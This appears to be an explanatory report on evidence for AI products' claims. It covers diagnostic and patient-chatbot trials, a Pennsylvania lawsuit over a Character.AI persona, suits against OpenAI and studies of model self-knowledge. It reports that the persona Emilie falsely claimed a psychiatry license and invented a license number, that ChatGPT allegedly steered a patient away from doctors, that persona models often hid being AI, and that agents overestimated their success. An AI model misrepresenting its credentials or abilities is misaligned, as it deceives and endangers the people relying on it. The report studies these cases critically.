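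The study supports the claim that, in simulated cases, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis more often than generalist physicians working alone. It does not support the claim that MAI-DxO is "more accurate than doctors", because it left out specialists. It also does not show that MAI-DxO would diagnose real patients equally well, because the simulated patient gives accurate findings on request, while real patients forget things and get dates wrong. And the journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, so they provide little evidence of how the system would handle much more common problems, such as ordinary headaches.

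A claim that MAI-DxO improves patients' health would need a trial with patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment, and doctors might have reached the same diagnosis two days later without the delay harming the patient. Microsoft reported the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which could easily lead a hospital buyer to infer more than the study showed.

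Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, makes a similar criticism of multiple-choice exams in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft plans to address part of the problem in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study would show whether MAI-DxO's skill carries over to real patients. To learn whether it helps them recover faster, researchers would also have to track their health and compare it with that of patients who did not use the system.

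An earlier study used records from real emergency patients. An OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases, against 55 percent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). With 76 cases, chance alone could move the model's score by about ten points in either direction. The researchers gave the model only text, while doctors in an emergency room also use images, sounds and body language, as The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* notes. Hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down what mattered, which someone using a chatbot at home has to do alone.

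### When the public asked the questions

The best evidence on how well people manage this comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial led by researchers at Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that they were ill. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache.

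Three doctors wrote ten such scenarios. For each, they agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person did up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

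When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models on average named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the best action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2 percent.

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's odds were 0.88 and its success rate was about 47 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing an action. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a benefit of up to about five percentage points, but probably not one of ten.

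The researchers could see where the models' knowledge got lost. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time on average, which is 72 percent of their rate when working alone. Participants then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. Multiplying these figures gives

0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34.

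This is only a rough account, since some participants may have thought of a condition that the model never mentioned.

Part of the loss happened because users left out information. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

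Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of them were correct. Participants' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. An average exam score would not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

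The models' exam scores had little correlation with these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same medical conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it gave the right answer.

Critics could fairly object that the participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients and had nothing at stake. A frightened person might describe symptoms more carefully, or less. The scenarios also involved common conditions, which people may recognize without help, so a chatbot could be more useful for rare ones. And patients can do without the name of their condition if they go to the right place for care. The chatbots had no detectable effect on how often participants chose the right place. The trial is therefore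 better evidence that these chatbots failed to help than that they made people's decisions worse.

Lack of medical training explains only part of the problem. In earlier research that the Oxford team cites, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and did worse than the AI working alone. Products sold to experts therefore still need to be tested with the people who will use them.

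### Would newer models do better?

Bean, Payne and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old. The 34.5 percent figure is therefore not the success rate of people using a current chatbot. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users of those models would also do better.

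Newer models could recover some of the loss by asking better questions, as MAI-DxO does. A user who forgets to mention a stiff neck would then have another chance to mention it. But the model also has to make its best suggestion stand out, and a model with more medical knowledge could make the user's choice harder if it lists six possibilities.

The trial also gives a reason not to assume that users get better results from a better model. Working alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often (99.2 percent) and Command R+ least often (90.8 percent). In conversations with people, Command R+ mentioned one most often (73.2 percent, against 67.0 percent for Llama 3), although that gap is within the margin of error. Command R+'s users still listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

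The Science studies of MAI-DxO and of emergency patients tested newer models, but not whether ordinary people make better decisions with a chatbot's help. The most encouraging later evidence is the Czech trial of therapy chatbots, which involved a different task. Depression scores fell more among people who used ordinary ChatGPT for three weeks than among people who got no treatment. A company that says a newer model has solved the problem the Oxford team found would need to repeat their trial with that model.

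### Users who were sure it helped

Customers can be far wrong about whether a product helped them, although asking them would save companies much of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed this in 2025 with a randomized trial of 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed.

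The programmers expected the AI tools to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI than without it, with a margin of error from about 2 to 39 percent.

The slowdown may no longer exist. In February 2026 METR reported early results from a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

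These later results are more favorable to the tools, but the programmers' earlier judgments were still wrong. They were experts who had done the tasks themselves, and they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. A survey like the one behind Microsoft's Copilot advertisements would have recorded a productivity gain.

For a therapy app, customers' reports deserve more weight in one respect, because the app is partly supposed to change how people feel. A customer who says "I feel less anxious" is probably right, but one who says "the app made me less anxious" is making the same kind of guess as the programmers did.

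### Testing products that keep changing

AI companies can reply that a trial is too slow to be useful. The Oxford results came out about 16 months after the last participant finished, and by then the companies had replaced the models.

Most of that delay was not caused by the trial itself. The researchers collected all their data in under eight weeks, and they paid the participants

1,298 × £2.25 ≈ £2,900

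in total. Staff, software and doctors' time would add to the bill, but a large company could afford to repeat such a trial for every major version. Nor would it have to wait for a journal to publish the results before advertising them.

The reply is stronger for claims about health. Researchers can learn within minutes whether someone chose to call an ambulance, but they need weeks to learn whether depression has eased, and perhaps years to learn whether a diagnostic tool saves lives. For claims about these slower outcomes, a company needs quicker evidence between trials.

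Simulated users are the cheapest option. Bean, Payne and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, well above the rate for real people. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would struggle to choose an action, and did not predict at all those in which they would struggle to name conditions.

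Simulations are still useful for finding faults. A simulated patient that describes its symptoms fully is easy to advise, so a chatbot that gives it dangerous advice is not ready for real patients. A company could also make its simulated patients more realistic by basing them on transcripts from real users, including people who leave out symptoms or ignore advice. It would then have to check that the simulation predicts the results of new participants. Until the simulation passes that check, a good score on it is not evidence that users will benefit.

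Monitoring a medical chatbot after release involves real people with real illnesses, and a popular product can gather data on thousands of them within days. But the data a company collects most easily, such as ratings and repeat visits, mainly show whether people like the product. The company could instead ask users a week later where they had gone for care and what a doctor had found. Many would not answer, but the company would learn about some cases in which the chatbot's advice had been wrong.

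A company could make this monitoring more informative by releasing an update to randomly chosen users first, but this would show only whether the new version is better than the old one. If the old version was no better than a web search, the company still has to compare the new version with a web search before it can say that the product helps.

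## What follows when a chatbot says it is a licensed professional?

An investigator for Pennsylvania's licensing agency told a chatbot called Emilie about feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment and, when asked directly, gave an invalid Pennsylvania medical license number. The state sued the company behind Emilie over that answer on May 1, 2026, although nobody at the company had written it.

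### What Emilie told the investigator

Emilie is a character on Character.AI, a website and app from Character Technologies where users design chatbots with particular personalities for others to talk to. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the service has more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 18 million characters. The investigator searched for "psychiatry", found a large number of characters and picked Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

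The investigator asked whether Emilie could assess whether medication might help. "Well technically, I could," the chatbot replied, adding that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave the number PS306189.

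A careful patient would ask these same questions, and the truthful answer was always that Emilie is software and has no license. That is true even if the questions were leading, as the company could object.

### A case without a patient

The state is suing under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids any person to practice medicine, or attempt to offer to practice it, without a valid license. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026), the state argues that the chatbot held itself out as a licensed doctor and used the title of psychiatrist. Holding oneself out means presenting oneself to the public as entitled to practice.

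Under the act, a court can order someone to stop without proof that anyone was hurt. Pennsylvania therefore doesn't need an injured patient or expert testimony that Emilie's advice was poor, and its case would be much the same if the advice had been excellent.

It is harder to decide who legally held itself out as a doctor. Emilie is not a legal person, and Character Technologies, which is a legal person, never called itself a doctor. To link the two, the state alleges that the company practices medicine by "allowing" the character to talk to the public while claiming to be a licensed doctor. A judge could find that this stretches a law that legislators wrote with human impostors in mind. But the company's own model generates every reply, so the company does more than allow the conversation.

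Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on that request and no settlement.

### "Treated as fiction"

Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but said it tells users that its characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*). According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that a user who has been told an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

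Fiction is a serious defense. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't need a license, and the words "You are her patient" read like the start of a game. The investigator had also created a character to talk to the others, so the company can say both sides were playing parts. However, a television surgeon can't ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to assess them. The argument about reliance is also weaker here than it would be against a claim for damages, because the state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on Emilie. It may still help the company argue that no reasonable user would think a character was holding itself out as a real doctor.

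The company can also point out that a user created Emilie. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and a user may well have written the character's short description. The license number is different because the company's model produced it during the conversation. If the user's instructions told Emilie to claim a Pennsylvania license, the user would share more of the blame. The company's records should show what the instructions said.

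### When a disclaimer contradicts the claim

In the FTC's acne-app example, the notice "for entertainment purposes only" fails because it contradicts the promise of better skin. FTC staff accept disclosures that limit a claim without contradicting it. For example, a seller who claims that nasal strips quiet snoring can add a notice beside that claim saying the strips don't treat sleep apnea, since both statements can be true. Readers of the acne app's description can't believe both of its statements, and those who badly want clear skin will probably ignore the notice.

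Emilie's answer conflicts in a similar way with Character.AI's general disclaimer. The answer was specific and responded to the exact question a worried patient would ask. Staff also warn that nothing else in an advertisement should contradict a disclosure. A printed advertisement doesn't change after the company checks it, but a chatbot can contradict its disclaimer at any point in a conversation.

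The comparison with the acne app holds only for some Character.AI users. People held a flashing phone to their face to treat acne, so "entertainment" was never a believable description of that app. Character.AI does sell entertainment. Someone writing a hospital drama needs a character who claims to be a psychiatrist, and the disclaimer is consistent with that character's claim to be licensed. The two conflict when a user describes real symptoms and asks whether the doctor is licensed in their state.

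The FTC's test is whether Emilie still misleads a significant minority of users. To find out, researchers could show several hundred typical users the whole conversation, with the disclaimer in its usual place, and ask whether they think a licensed doctor was involved. The survey should also ask whether they think a real psychiatrist supervises the chatbot, since some people may believe this even when they know they are talking to software.

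The software often can't distinguish a novelist from a patient. Dropping the role unnecessarily briefly interrupts the novelist's story, but staying in it may lead the patient to put off seeing a doctor. A sensible rule would be for the chatbot to drop the role whenever a user asks whether its credentials are real, even if the question might be part of the story. A setting could let users turn this rule off for stories they have written themselves.

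According to Dechert, a bill that passed the New York State Senate in May 2026 would not let chatbot operators escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a non-human system. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day. The bill was then awaiting action in the Assembly.

### What the bankruptcy changes

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts government agencies enforcing public safety rules, as long as they aren't collecting money. Pennsylvania is seeking a court order, not damages, so its lawsuit can probably continue.

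The company in the case may soon no longer own the platform, though. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes a deal in which Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would buy the platform, its brand and its AI models for over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete both deals around December 31.

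Character Technologies is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This could protect the buyer from having to pay for past conduct, but the buyer would still have to follow licensing laws. If a character claimed to be a licensed doctor after the sale, Pennsylvania could take action against the new owner, though it might have to start a new case.

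In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court the nine conditions they would want any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that one condition is the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The standard sale contract that the company filed in November contained none of the nine, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The judge could still add some of them when approving the sale. The buyer has promised to maintain the company's "high safety and privacy standards", but this is a weak commitment because the states' complaint is that those standards were too low.

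The sale also shows that a chatbot's promises of confidentiality matter, as well as its false claims to hold a credential. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that when two consumer groups tested a Character.AI therapist, it promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". A human therapist usually has a legal duty of confidentiality, but the chatbot had none, and adult users' chat histories will go to the buyer along with the platform. The company says this will let people keep using their accounts and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer, but the therapist's promise is still untrue.

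### Rules about words and rules about the service

Pennsylvania is using an old law, but other states have written new ones. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, extended the state's existing ban on impersonating health professionals to AI. It covers an AI system's advertising and what the system does in use, including a chatbot's replies. The system may not use terms that imply its advice comes from a licensed human, and each use is a separate violation.

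A company can comply with AB 489 by making its chatbot stop claiming a license, and the chatbot can still discuss depression. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Ruder uses "ban" for rather different rules. The table draws mainly on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Some details on Colorado also come from *6 states regulating AI in mental health* (Becker's Behavioral Health), and some on Illinois from *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* (Daily Herald).

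| State | Limits on words | Limits on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist, and no implying that confidentiality rules protect users | A licensed professional must deliver psychotherapy |
| Illinois | No advertising a chatbot as a therapy tool without a licensed professional's involvement | No AI therapy without a licensed professional's involvement |
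| Maine | None reported | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Nevada | No claiming that AI can provide professional mental health care | Similar to Illinois |
| Rhode Island (from January 2027) | No advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | No providing therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Tennessee | No AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | None reported |
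| Vermont | No advertising mental health services unless a professional provides them | No AI delivering such services independently |

Emilie's description alone would probably violate Tennessee's law. An app that offered the same conversation but called itself a wellness coach might not, though it would violate Illinois's law if a court considered the conversation therapy. Quartz (2026) reports that Utah allows mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them.

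The two kinds of rule need different justifications. A rule against claiming a license is easy to defend, because the claim is false whenever a chatbot makes it and no honest company needs it. A rule against offering the service also stops a chatbot that tells the truth about itself and helps people. Under the FTC's rules, a company can advertise a benefit if it has a good enough trial, but in Illinois it couldn't offer unsupervised AI therapy even with an excellent one. Vermont makes an exception for research that an ethics or privacy board has approved, according to Digital Health Insights. Researchers could run something like the Therabot trial there, but the company couldn't sell the same chatbot afterwards without a professional to provide the service.

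Supporters of the bans can reply that a license also makes therapists accountable, since they can lose it for misconduct and patients know where to complain. The therapy trials so far also lasted only weeks or months, and staff read Therabot's replies. These are good reasons to require supervision now, but they don't justify a permanent ban that no evidence can lift.

Many of the state laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for therapy even though companies don't market them for it, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans, and those users may ask a general chatbot the same questions instead.

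### Can a chatbot practice medicine without claiming a license?

Several people have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT did rather than over a title it used. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued the company in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that Winters uploaded X-rays and laboratory results and that GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. GPT-4o also allegedly designed a personal recovery plan and persuaded Winters that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and could be deadly.

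In July 2025 Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's summary, reports that Winters's doctors blamed it on long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. The suit's eight claims include defective design, failure to warn, practicing medicine without a license and breaking California's recent AI health law. If that last claim rests on AB 489, Winters will have to explain how a law that took effect in January 2026 covers advice given in 2025.

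OpenAI told CBS News that it did not design ChatGPT to replace professional health care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). A product's intended purpose matters a great deal under the FDA's rules, but it does not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT gave one man a diagnosis and told him to avoid doctors.

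At least three other suits against OpenAI make similar allegations:

- A complaint over a fatal overdose alleges that ChatGPT recommended doses and combinations of drugs, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.
- In October, David Rosenthal of Washington State alleged that the chatbot had helped choose medications and given dosage instructions before a mental health crisis that led to a hospital stay (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).
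- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

To decide the unlicensed-practice claims in these cases, judges must distinguish medical information from medical practice. One possible standard is whether the advice applies to a particular person. A website that lists the causes of dizziness gives everyone the same information, while a doctor reads one patient's test results and decides what to do. By that standard, the alleged advice to Winters looks like practice. But so does telling a parent that a child with a fever of 104 degrees needs to see a doctor today, which a chatbot should say. If judges applied the standard strictly, companies might make their chatbots refuse to answer useful questions along with dangerous ones.

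Defective-design claims avoid this problem because they concern whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs then have to prove the design caused the injury. Winters, for example, would have to show that a safer chatbot would have urged him to see a doctor and that he would have gone in time.

### How often do models admit to being AI?

A single conversation can show that a chatbot is able to claim a license, but not how often it does. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025) measured how often 16 models with downloadable weights disclosed that they were AIs. In each of 19,200 trials, Diep told a model to act as a professional and then asked where its expertise came from.

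At the first such question, models playing a financial advisor disclosed this 30.8 percent of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon only 3.5 percent. This is worrying because a patient has more to lose from trusting a fake surgeon than most people have from trusting a fake advisor. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often. One with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) disclosed 61.4 percent of the time, while one with 70 billion did so 4.1 percent of the time.

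In a further experiment, Diep told the models explicitly that they could disclose being AI, and disclosure rose from 23.7 to 65.8 percent. The models could evidently give the honest answer, but for many, the instruction to play a role took priority. This weakens the defense that a company cannot control what its characters say, because one extra instruction made a large difference. The models still failed to disclose about a third of the time, however, and the experiment didn't measure how often they invent a license number, which is a more serious falsehood than not disclosing that they are software.

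In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often AI models warn that they are not doctors or cannot replace one. They gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, divided equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and searched the answers for phrases giving such a warning. The share of answers with a warning fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images.

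Leaving out a warning is different from claiming a license, and the researchers did not test whether the warnings changed anyone's behavior. Companies may have dropped them partly because users found them repetitive, or because the answers had improved. People probably learn to skip warnings when every answer about a sore throat includes one. But so few answers now include warnings that a company relying on disclaimers is relying mostly on notices elsewhere in its product, which users may have read once, months ago.

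Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages don't measure failure rates for chatbots on sale in December 2026. Emilie's answers show that at least one product still had the problem this spring. A repeat of Diep's experiment on current models should add real symptoms and a sincere question about a license. It should also test the finished products, because a company's own instructions can change the result.

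### Advertising, defect or neither?

The description "Doctor of psychiatry" is the part of Emilie's case that most resembles advertising, because it is fixed text that appears in search results before a conversation starts and the company can review it. The FTC defines advertising broadly enough that a court could probably treat the description as a claim the company publishes, even if a user wrote it.

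The FTC requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. This rule fits a chatbot's replies less well, because the company can't check each one in advance. But it is workable for claims to hold a medical license, because the company already knows its chatbot has none and can forbid all such claims before release. The rule is much harder to apply to a reply such as "I can help you with your anxiety", which may be true of one version of the product and false of the next.

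Treating a false license claim as a product defect makes sense when someone gets hurt. A jury can then ask whether a safer design was available, and an experiment like Diep's would be useful evidence that it was. But Pennsylvania's investigator was not injured. A law limited to defects would do nothing about Emilie until a real patient was harmed, while licensing laws allow a state to act earlier.

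Some false statements should have no legal consequences. If a user asks a chatbot to play a psychiatrist in a comedy and it claims to have a diploma, nobody has been deceived. This exception should cover stories that the user knowingly sets up, but not every conversation on a platform that its company describes as entertainment, because a person who searches there for "psychiatry" may not be looking for a story.

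A company that wants to rely on its safeguards should also be able to show that they work. Suppose it claims that its characters falsely confirm a license in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which a user sincerely asks. It would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. The platform has 18 million characters, so the tests would have to cover a random sample of those that present themselves as professionals, including obscure ones the company has never looked at.

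## How well do AI models know what they can do?

A chatbot's maker can forbid it from claiming to hold a medical license, because that claim is always false. But a coding assistant's claim that it can fix a bug will be true for some bugs and false for others, and its user needs to know which.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure called P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, according to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since asked how well agents know what they can do. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running commands and editing files.

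Researchers ask models for two kinds of estimate. In-advance confidence is a model's estimate, before it attempts a task, of its chance of success, which helps a user decide whether to give it the task. After-the-fact confidence is the model's estimate, once it has an answer, of the chance that the answer is correct, which helps a user decide whether to check it.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model estimates its chances on five tasks and then attempts them:

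| Task | Estimated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Success |
| B | 0.9 | Failure |
| C | 0.8 | Success |
| D | 0.8 | Failure |
| E | 0.7 | Failure |

Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. Here it is

0.82 − 0.40 = 0.42.

Calibration is a stricter standard than having no overconfidence on average. A calibrated model succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks for which it estimates an 80 percent chance of success, and likewise at every other level. A model that estimates a 90 percent chance for half its tasks and 10 percent for the other half, but succeeds at half of each group, is badly calibrated even though it is not overconfident on average.

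The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

(0.1² + 0.9² + 0.2² + 0.8² + 0.7²) ÷ 5 = 0.398.

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.25, so this model would have done better by doing that.

Discriminatory power is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. The success got the higher estimate in three of them and tied in two, so the AUROC is

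(3 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67.

If the model had instead estimated a 0.4 chance of success for every task, it would have had no overconfidence and a better Brier score, 0.24. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, the same as chance, and its estimates would not have helped a user choose which of the five tasks to hand over.

The original estimates have the opposite fault. They contain some information about which tasks are harder, but they are too high on average, and a user who trusted the two estimates of 0.9 would have seen one of those tasks fail. Subtracting 0.42 from every estimate would correct the average and reduce the Brier score to 0.22, while leaving the AUROC at 0.67. No such correction can help the constant forecast, because it gives every task the same estimate.

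A good self-description needs discriminatory power, so that users can decide which tasks to hand over first, and calibration, so that they can judge whether even the most promising task is worth the risk.

### Contracts for a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured both qualities in three experiments on programming, where automated tests can show whether an answer works.

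In the first experiment, researchers showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. The models had to estimate their chance of solving each task without solving it, and the instructions warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The models then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, which means their estimates were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they solved from those they failed.

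In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each offer. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The model could see its earlier decisions and results, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

For most of the models, the researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all of those models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible nine-contract sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts overall were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average. A model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over nine.

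GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or the number of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. This is possible because the expected profit per contract is

0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

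If a model accepts every contract, solvable or not, it makes no profit, however well its estimates rank the contracts. If it accepts 65 percent of the solvable contracts and 35 percent of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents per contract. Its ranking may be no better than before, but the model now uses it to decide which contracts to accept.

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it makes poor decisions with them. Barkan and colleagues found that the estimates were to blame. If a model gives itself an 80 percent chance, accepting looks worth

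0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60.

Accepting is then the sensible choice, but if the model actually succeeds at only half of such contracts, they are worth nothing on average. Each model almost always accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success exceeded a certain threshold and declined the rest. The models were also averse to risk, with thresholds above 50 percent. This explains why a small loss of confidence could have a large effect. A model with a threshold of 75 percent will decline many contracts once its typical estimate falls from 80 to 70 percent.

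The researchers call these decisions approximately rational, which is a weaker finding than it sounds. The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same line of their reply, which made consistency easy. The researchers also worked out how much each model valued money and checked that it valued having more over having less. But their method guarantees this result. If p is the threshold, a model that is indifferent at p must value the next dollar at

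(1 − p) ÷ p

times the previous one, and that number is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100 percent. The real evidence is the consistent threshold, which is enough to show that the models' decisions followed their estimates.

### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

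Barkan and colleagues expected these estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but most did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The AUROC was significantly higher after the work than at the first step for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative. Later, it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail.

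In the first two experiments, the researchers turned off reasoning, the hidden working that many models produce before they answer, because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before predicting whether it would succeed. People often use these models with reasoning on, so the results may not apply to that use. The third experiment included models with reasoning, and they predicted no better than the others.

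The contracts also left out tasks that some models solved and others failed, so the contracts may have been easier to tell apart than real jobs. All three experiments involved code, and none compared the models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own performance on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better.

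### A finished answer can be reassuring

Kaddour and colleagues repeated the exercise with harder tasks and newer models. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changes to 107 lines of code across four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The estimates therefore concern what a model of the same kind can do, and the copy making them was not judging its own work.

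| Model | Average estimate after seeing the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The AUROC was slightly lower for all three models after they saw the finished code, although seeing it should have made their estimates more informative. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

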